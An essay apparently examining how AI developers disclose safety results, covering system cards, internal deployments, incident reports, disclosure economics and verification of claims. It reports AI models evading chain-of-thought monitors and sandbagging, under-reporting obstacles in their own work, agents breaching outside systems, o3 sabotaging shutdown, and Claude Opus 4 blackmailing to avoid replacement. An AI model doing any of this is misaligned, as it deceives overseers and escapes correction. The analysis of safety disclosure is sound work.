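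For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model reads, OpenAI reports only the average in the main comparison. Resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. Still, if attempts are again assumed to be independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker of the kind that OpenAI used in training. OpenAI also had an outside company, Gray Swan, run attacks.

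The alignment chapter covers whether Astra stays within limits when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind its staff give the model, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement also described a new test, informed by the July intrusion at Hugging Face, that gives a model a very hard or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI lists as a limitation of its alignment results that a model may behave better when it detects a test. The card also includes results from two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

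OpenAI's findings on monitorability (how easily people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought) are the most credible in the card because they are unwelcome. Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. Its inference that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning is more speculative. The trend continued with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, and that both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing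 their work.

The last large chapter covers OpenAI's decisions about dangerous abilities. In such chapters, a developer can publish many numbers without showing how it reached its decision. Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example. Teams used the model to write biological research plans, and graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it.

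### How many models come with safety results

According to The Indian Express, the technology research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a safety result for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), and the result was available at or before launch in only nine (1.1%). It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with general assurances, which SemiAnalysis did not count.

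These percentages probably make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so many of the 857 must be minor versions. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers, who also release many variants, so this count can't be used to compare the two countries. More worryingly, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests for all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

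The companies may still have tested their models privately, and the public cannot match some test results to a product. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Its tests have found serious risks, but it anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Even Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute considers more transparent than its Chinese peers, published no results on how well its GLM-5.2 resists attackers who try to hijack it as an agent. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran such tests itself.

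Western developers have a different problem. They rarely report the same safety tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recorded which benchmark results developers had reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The developers had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and coding. On nine benchmarks of safety and responsible behaviour, they had reported only five, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. Stanford HAI notes that the companies do run internal safety tests, so a missing result does not mean that nobody tested the model. But customers cannot tell from the reported results which of the seven models is hardest to misuse.

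Developers have also published some cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later.

All three companies have improved since then. Google's documents for Argon are far longer than its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI now publishes cards even for updates to existing models. One such card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026), includes results on jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment. xAI published a card with Grok 4.1 in November 2025, although the model's column is empty in both of Stanford HAI's tables.

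### Models used inside the company

Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a company that uses a model only internally has no occasion to publish one, even if the model writes most of the company's code.

Cards for released models do not fill this gap. In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and in November it reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz accused the company of gaslighting its readers, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, perhaps as much as 3. Strictly speaking, the two findings are compatible, because METR's main estimate is below 2 and refers to a stronger model that Anthropic had kept internal. But a reader who wants to know how fast Anthropic is progressing needs information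 about that internal model, and the card describes a different one.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes that developers report separately on models they deploy internally. The proposal covers any model that a developer uses for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, whether or not the public can also use it. Other writers count only models that nobody outside the company can use, which would leave out a released model that also has access to the next model's training code.

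| Subject | Examples of what developers would report | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; what share of internal computing they use | Competitors learn about unreleased models and may speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Competitors learn working methods |
| Safety measures | How staff monitor the models; how they have tried to fool the monitors | Attackers learn where the weak points are |
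| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff respond to misbehaviour | Poor internal rules damage its reputation |

Charnock and colleagues propose limiting these drawbacks by having developers publish summaries and give the details only to regulators and trusted evaluators. Companies have already disclosed some of this information without obvious harm. Anthropic reported that it spent 24 hours testing the alignment of Mythos Preview before using it widely inside the company, and that staff who used the model became about four times as productive on average.

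If companies won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond? How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones? Which safeguards does it use? What share of the changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review? In its section on the internal use of Astra, OpenAI answers the third question and part of the first. It does not give the share of changes that people review. That figure would help outsiders judge how much of its development the company has handed over to its models.

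They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of these models changes significantly. A fixed schedule lets outsiders see when a report is late. The condition for reporting sooner is harder to enforce, because the company decides whether a change is significant. One suggestion they discuss is to report whenever something invalidates the company's previous argument that the model is safe.

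Outsiders would still have trouble checking the answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think developers have little incentive to mislead, since California's SB 53 requires them to publish their frameworks, which creates a record that regulators can hold against them later. This seems too optimistic, because a written record deters false statements only if someone can find out that they were false, and few people can when the model never leaves the company. Charnock and colleagues also mention that companies may avoid examining their own practices closely if they have to publish what they find, a risk that the proposal could make worse.

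### Incident reports

A developer can plan a system card months ahead and choose which tests to include, but it controls much less when an incident occurs. In three cases from 2026, models broke into other organisations' systems.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's technical report on 26 August |
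| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare in Australia | June | By September | September, from the Australian prime minister |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI realised only four days after the announcement that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Its monitoring was evidently too slow at the time. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it has since introduced strict controls to fix weaknesses the incident revealed. The technical report came out 37 days after the discovery, together with reports from METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated separately.

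Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April, so the public did not learn of the earliest case for at least three months. Anthropic came forward itself, but two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when any developer had good reason to search its own records.

The Australian breach, of a government health portal according to The Indian Express, took at least two months to become public.

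For the Anthropic and Australian cases, the table gives only the latest possible date of discovery. Readers need the actual date to tell whether a company was slow to notice a breach and needs better monitoring, or noticed it quickly but said nothing and has a problem with honesty. A useful incident report should say when the event happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the victim.

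Even then, the public would mostly hear about incidents with outside victims. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm or near-harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But the database's editors rely on submissions from sources such as journalists. If a model tries to copy itself out of a company's servers and fails, there may be no witness outside the company. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose those attempts too.

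## Why a developer would disclose anything

A developer has no obvious reason to report a model's failed escape attempt that nobody outside the company noticed, although the public would be better off knowing about it. People who argue for disclosure often conflate the benefit to outsiders with a company's reason to disclose, but the benefit is much easier to show.

### What the public would gain

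The argument that disclosure benefits the public rests on three claims: outsiders catch errors the developer missed, society can prepare for models' new abilities if it hears about them in time, and companies behave better when they know others will find out what they did.

There is good evidence for the first claim. David Thiel could find images of child abuse through LAION-5B because the list was public. In May 2025, OpenAI opened a website about its safety tests. Within days, Palisade Research, an outside group, announced that OpenAI's model o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even after testers told it to allow the shutdown. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) mentions both events.

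Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article from the same spring, gives a weaker example. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, and the article suggests that external experts might have spotted the mistake. But OpenAI later admitted that some of its own testers had felt that something was off. It released the update anyway because its other results looked good, so another warning might not have helped.

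Outsiders also need to know how a company ran its tests to find mistakes in them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports were among the most detailed of the time, but all three left things out, and each contained useful details that the other two lacked. Even a well-documented test may be a poor guide to what a model does in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

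Disclosure helps outsiders prepare only if it comes early enough. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their models were close to helping non-experts make biological weapons. Biosecurity experts can act on such a warning if they receive it months before the model is released. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, therefore told Transformer that companies should disclose a dangerous ability soon after they notice it. His argument supports early disclosure to people who can act on it, but not necessarily to everyone. Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted companies to share general lessons widely but detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

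### Whether publicity changes conduct

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports the third claim, arguing that outside assessment gives developers an incentive to make their models safer. This is plausible, and some cases are encouraging. Critics complained in 2025 when Google, OpenAI and xAI published safety documents late or not at all. All three have since done better, though nobody knows how much the complaints contributed.

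Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for a more systematic answer in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published on leading AI models between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The team kept the 211 that were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and that might count as a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria the researchers had set in advance for significant risk.

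For each of the 179 findings, the researchers searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and said explicitly that it was responding to the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases, or 86%. Governments did not do much more. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

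The study counts a developer as not having responded if it quietly retrained its model or announced a fix without mentioning who had found the problem, so it doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings. It also can't detect risks that companies avoided because they expected outsiders to look for them. But it could overstate evaluators' influence in other cases, since a company may credit an evaluator for a change it was going to make anyway.

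Still, the result counts against the claim about publicity. A company that has fixed a publicly known flaw should want people to know, unless its lawyers object to the admission. In six of the seven cases, there is no announcement of a fix. The study tests voluntary disclosure only indirectly, because the findings came from outsiders. But bad publicity that a company did not choose should, if anything, put more pressure on it than a document it wrote itself.

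Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. A bad evaluation result seems to have more effect when someone is responsible for asking what the company did about it.

### What the developer gains

Companies disclose things for reasons of their own, and these explain fairly well which things they choose.

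Recruitment is one of the oldest reasons to disclose. Researchers build their careers on published work, so a company that forbids them to publish has to offer something else, usually money. Apple kept its AI research secret until December 2016, when Ruslan Salakhutdinov, its new head of AI research, told a conference that his staff would be able to publish. Many people in the field thought the secrecy had made it harder for Apple to hire.

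Scientific credit goes partly to the company but mostly to the people who did the work. In 2017, eight researchers at Google described the transformer in a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper made them well known, and OpenAI used the design for its GPT models. All eight had left Google by 2023. A company can earn credit with less risk on some subjects than on others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), an analysis of companies' incentives, points out that research on how models work inside is relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some research on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to get past the defences.

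Disclosure can also win customers' trust. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong, says that outside assessments can help build confidence in developers' safety claims. That confidence should matter most to businesses, which may have to explain to their own auditors why they bought a model. IBM, which topped the transparency index, sells mainly to businesses, as does Writer, whose score rose. But Amazon and Anthropic also have many business customers and scored less than half as high as IBM, so business customers evidently do not insist on most of what the index measures.

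Developers of open-weight models want other people to build on those models. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it did not make its money by selling access to models, and that it would benefit from the tools and improvements that outsiders made. People need the weights, a licence and instructions to use such a model, but they don't need to know what it was trained on. This would explain why DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release so much and still have low transparency scores.

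A company that describes its methods early may also see them become the standard for everyone. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways for outsiders to test leading models, and the company says it hopes to inform emerging standards. The advice may well be good, but a developer gains if the rules everyone must follow resemble what it already does, and companies that publish nothing have less say in those rules.

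Finally, a developer may want to pressure its rivals. Shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Michael Gerstenhaber, who led its AI platform product, told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to put "pressure on all the labs" to improve safely. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. Such pressure seems to have worked when OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures and Anthropic responded by publishing its own.

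Some people at these companies may think the public has a right to know. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* similarly says that companies may do more safety research than their commercial interests would suggest, because their leaders or staff care about it.

Most of these motives give a company more reason to disclose good results than bad ones, since announcing that its model failed a test does not obviously attract customers or researchers. But economists have argued that, under certain conditions, companies will publish nearly all their bad results too.

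### When silence counts as bad news

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot lie, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom showed that if disclosing costs nothing, the buyer should assume that any missing fact is very unfavourable, and the salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman published the same basic result that year.

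Suppose that every AI developer has tested its model's safety and knows its own score. All scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and each developer wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible. If only developers with scores above 80 published them, the silent developers would have an average score of 40, and sensible readers would assume 40 for each of them. Every silent developer with a score above 40 would then do better to publish. Once they had, the remaining silent developers would average 20, and those above 20 would want to publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

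In practice, many firms keep quiet. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia offered an explanation by adding a cost of disclosure, such as the expense of verifying a result or the loss when a competitor learns from it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives a simple version of the model. Call the cost c and measure it on the same scale as the scores. A developer that publishes a score of x ends up with x − c, while a silent developer gets the average score of everyone who is silent. The developers below some threshold T stay silent, and their average is T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

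T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c

| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | Share of developers | What readers assume about a silent developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically nobody | 0% | A score of 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 20% | A score of 10 |
| 30 | Those below 60 | 60% | A score of 30 |
| 50 or more | Everybody | 100% | A score of 50 |

A higher cost therefore makes silence more common and less suspicious. When c is 30, a developer with an above-average score of 55 still says nothing, because it would get 25 from publishing and 30 from staying silent. Readers would be wrong to take its silence as proof of a terrible model.

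Smith also concludes that a developer that doesn't yet know its score should hope nobody discloses anything. If everyone were silent, readers would assume a score of 50 for each developer, which is right on average. If disclosure is voluntary and takes 10 points off a developer's result, four developers in five disclose, and the average result falls to 42. An industry would therefore gain by agreeing to keep quiet, though a developer with an excellent score would be tempted to break the agreement. Society need not lose from disclosure even if developers do, since other people may gain if disclosure hurts developers because competitors learn something useful.

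### Why the theory fits AI badly

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of the 30 AI agents studied had no published results from the developer's internal safety tests. If the cost of disclosure were the only reason for this silence, it would have to be about 42 on the scale of 0 to 100. That seems too high for cost to be the whole explanation, and several of the theory's other assumptions also fail.

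In Milgrom's model the salesman cannot lie, but readers often cannot check what an AI developer tells them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. If a careless company can describe its tests as confidently as a careful one, the careful company gains less by publishing good results, and the careless one has less reason to worry that readers will find silence suspicious.

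Milgrom's buyer also knew when something was missing. Anyone can see that a new model has no system card, which is why OpenAI heard complaints about GPT-4.1. It is much harder to notice that a 200-page card omits one test that went badly. Readers can compare cards from different companies to find gaps, but this won't reveal a missing test that only one company has thought of.

Readers also cannot tell whether a silent developer has a bad result or no result. Smith describes a 1985 model of this situation by Ronald Dye. Suppose that disclosure is free again, but that half of all developers, chosen at random, have not tested their models and cannot prove it. Developers who ran the tests and scored below about 41 can then stay silent and pass as untested. Readers will assume that a silent developer would score about 41 on average, rather than the zero they would assume if everyone had run the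 tests. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, which buyers cannot tell from inconclusive ones. AI safety tests are often inconclusive, so developers have many opportunities to conceal bad results this way.

The theory also works only if readers think hard about what they have not been told. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where one player chose whether to show private information to another. Players showed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback, and the players who withheld information predicted this accurately on average. Chatbot users seldom learn what a company left out,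 so they get very little feedback of this kind, and most never read a system card.

Disclosure also carries risks for AI developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of outside assessors working within companies, lists security, intellectual property, legal exposure and reputation among the risks of publishing what such assessors find. The legal risk grows as a company reports dangers more openly, because anyone who later sues can use those reports as evidence. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling suggested safe harbours, which would protect companies from some liability for what they report.

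Verrecchia's model assumes that good news and bad news cost the same to publish, but bad news can cost an AI developer much more.

### The price of candour

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a 120-page system card, the company's first to include what it called a detailed alignment assessment. In one test, the model worked for a fictional company and could read its e-mail. The e-mails showed that another AI system was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running.

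Fortune reported the test the next day. Its headline, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), leaves out that the engineer did not exist, but the first sentence of the summary below it describes the test as fictional. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), doesn't mention a test either, although the article explains that the e-mails were fictional and that the model tried milder steps first. Notebookcheck, a technology site, put a blackmail rate of 84% in its headline. That rate came from a scenario Anthropic had built to leave the model a choice between blackmail and replacement. The article adds that such drastic acts remained rare in ordinary use.

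Another test that caused as much trouble showed that the model might report a user to the authorities if it believed the user was doing something seriously wrong. Goldman writes that Anthropic received a lot of abuse on social media for this "ratting behavior", and that some people said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. She worried that other developers would respond by saying less about their own models.

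The criticism was unfair to Anthropic in one respect. About a month later, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers, and models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek also resorted to blackmail at high rates. The public had associated the behaviour with Claude because Anthropic had looked for it and reported it first. A reader who chose a chatbot because of the May headlines would have avoided the company with the most informative safety report and might have picked a model that behaved just as badly.

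Goldman replies that hiding such results would breed mistrust and slow the adoption of AI. She also quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who says that the people who need this information are a small minority trying to keep track of the technology. If he is right, a company should judge a card by what specialists can do with it and accept some bad headlines. Managers in other industries also often publish bad news, which the simple models cannot explain. Smith says they may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if the news comes out late.

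Candour has fared better since then than Goldman feared. Safety reports from the leading American companies have become longer, and OpenAI has volunteered that its newer models are better at evading the people who monitor them. Customers did not desert Anthropic, which was successful enough to sell its shares to the public the following year. The headlines may still have done harm, since nobody knows how many customers the company would have had without them.

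Whether silence does a developer more damage than disclosure depends on how likely the truth is to come out. If there is a 50% chance of exposure, silence does more damage on average only if exposure would be more than twice as damaging as an early admission. If the chance is 5%, exposure would have to be more than 20 times as damaging. Millions of people use a released chatbot, so its developer should expect them to discover most of its bad behavior and may as well describe it first. A company has much less reason to worry about exposure when the model runs only on its own servers and only its employees see what it does.

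## What an outsider needs in order to check a claim

How likely a false claim is to be discovered depends largely on what the developer disclosed with it. One test of a useful disclosure is whether a competent outsider could use it to find out that the claim was false. OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-6 Astra on "diverse datasets" fails this test because almost nothing anyone could discover about the data would contradict it. The figures in the GPT-3 paper pass because anyone could have caught a tenfold overstatement of the training compute by multiplying three numbers.

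The test covers only checking. A warning that a model can help make weapons may be worth having even if nobody can verify it.

How much a developer has to disclose depends on the claim. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. A benchmark score means little without the details of the test. A claim that a model has no hidden aims is very hard to check, even with the weights.

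### Proofs from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an internal evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI did not name the model.

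Outsiders can usually do little to check a claim about a model they can't use, but a proof contains everything they need to check it. OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a file with no extra axioms and no "sorry" (a keyword that makes Lean skip a step), the theorem in the file is true. Checking this doesn't require knowing how OpenAI trained the model or trusting the company.

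Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. The Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), put the number at 127, or 34% of the 372 results. OpenAI had promised to add formal proofs as they became available, which may explain the difference.

People have to check the other results by hand. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a set of attempts at ten research-level problems, warned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the October release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI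 says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Any specialist could have found the error because the whole argument was public.

A Lean proof can still mislead a reader who does not check what it proves. If the AI system that translates a problem into Lean changes the problem slightly, the computer will verify the wrong theorem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. An expert has to compare them, but this should take much less time than checking the proofs.

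The written proof may also differ from the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. Take the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and the claim that it is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but p(0) is 1. ChatGPT, which they had asked to turn the argument into Lean, used the correct factors instead, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that the Lean file worked might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

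Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one lemma, the written paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. Elsewhere, the Lean code has a different bound on the effect of pressure, proved by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that it needs ordinary peer review because Lean has verified the theorem and not the paper. They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. No program can therefore guarantee a faithful translation of every text, though experts can still compare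 particular passages.

Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

### What the proofs leave open about the model

The Lean files are excellent evidence about mathematics, but readers need other information to judge how good the model is. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372 families, or about 234, which is 6% of the 4,000 problems it posed. Counting all 372 as solved would give 9%. They also point out that an earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 4,000 problems were harder or the earlier ones were selected more favorably, because OpenAI has not published the list of problems the model failed to solve.

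Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in August that OpenAI had announced ten mathematical advances costing under $2,000 each without saying how many attempts had failed. OpenAI improved on this in October by giving the total. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants it to disclose the failed problems too and told Scientific American that this is how open science works, Infobae reports.

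OpenAI said the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt took about the same amount, then based on the total, OpenAI used roughly 32 hours' worth of computing for every family it published.

No one can tell from a proof alone where its ideas came from. Infobae reported that two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denied it. The proof would look the same either way, so an investigator would need OpenAI's access logs, the prompts and the model's training data to settle the matter.

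Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind their mathematical results. OpenAI consulted the panel but, by Leech and colleagues' count, published prompts for only ten proofs. The panel also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that scientists cannot use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

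Later that month, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics, has a sound basis. Outsiders could not check this claim at all, because OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof secret while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, which is understandable after October's withdrawals, but OpenAI could have delayed the announcement as well.

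### A benchmark score

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that a preview of its reasoning model o3 had scored about 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 88% when it used far more computation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that the version released the following April scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI had also announced a score above 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, but Epoch AI, which maintains the problems, measured about 10% for the released model. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation, better software around the model, or a different selection of problems.

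All of the scores could have been accurate, because they belonged to different models or different tests under the same name. A reader of the first announcement could not have predicted how much those differences would matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* adds that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a supposedly independent benchmark, and that this became public only after the record score.

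The number of attempts a model gets can affect its score as much as the model itself does. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five. If the developer lets it try ten times and counts a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected score rises from 20% to 89%, because the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Unless readers know this rule and can correct for it, they will see "89%" and think the model is much more reliable than it is.

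Two scores for the same product may come from different configurations because, as Afridi and colleagues point out, tools and routing between models now count as part of the system.

Outsiders can more easily check whether benchmark questions appeared in a model's training data if they have the data, or at least a description of how the developer searched it. A search for identical passages will miss translated or reworded questions. Outsiders without the data can write new questions, or use a benchmark whose makers have kept some questions secret, and see whether the model scores lower on those than on the published ones.

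### What a test report has to contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It is based on a checklist by co-author Luca Righetti. Three lead authors independently extended the checklist, and outside specialists reviewed the result. A model report gets one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and none for the rest.

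The standard is about weapons, but most of its requirements make sense for any test. OpenAI's mathematics release, which also began as an evaluation, would meet some of them better than others.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it | What OpenAI published with the October papers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The released model may differ from the one tested | No name; the model is unreleased |
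| Task sample | The developer may have chosen easy tasks | A total of about 4,000 problems, but not the full list |
| Number of trials | More attempts raise the best score and narrow the uncertainty | Average compute per result; summaries of the attempts for ten families |
| Prompts and tools | Better prompts and tools can reveal abilities that a casual test misses | Prompts for ten proofs |
| Human baseline | A score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do | None as such, though many of the problems had defeated experts for decades |
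| Threshold fixed in advance | Otherwise the developer can decide afterwards what counts as a worrying result | OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish |
| Failures | Readers can see where the ability ends | The approximate number, but not which problems |

The human baseline and the threshold matter most when a developer concludes that a model is safe enough to release. A score of 60% on a test of laboratory skills is fairly reassuring if trained virologists score 90%, and alarming if they score 30%. The report should also describe who set the baseline and how much time they had, since tired volunteers with no incentive are easy to outscore. Under STREAM, developers should also state what evidence would have contradicted their conclusion. Mowshowitz found no such statement in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2.

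*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three model reports with the STREAM standard. All three came out before the standard did, so their developers were not refusing to follow an agreed rule when they left details out. Companies that omit the same details now have less of an excuse.

STREAM measures how fully a developer describes a test, not whether the test was good. A company could earn every point by carefully describing a test of 20 easy questions, though readers would at least see that the questions were easy.

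### What "none observed" is worth

Developers often report that a model never did something dangerous in their tests. Readers cannot interpret this without the number of trials.

If a model fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives satisfies

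(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
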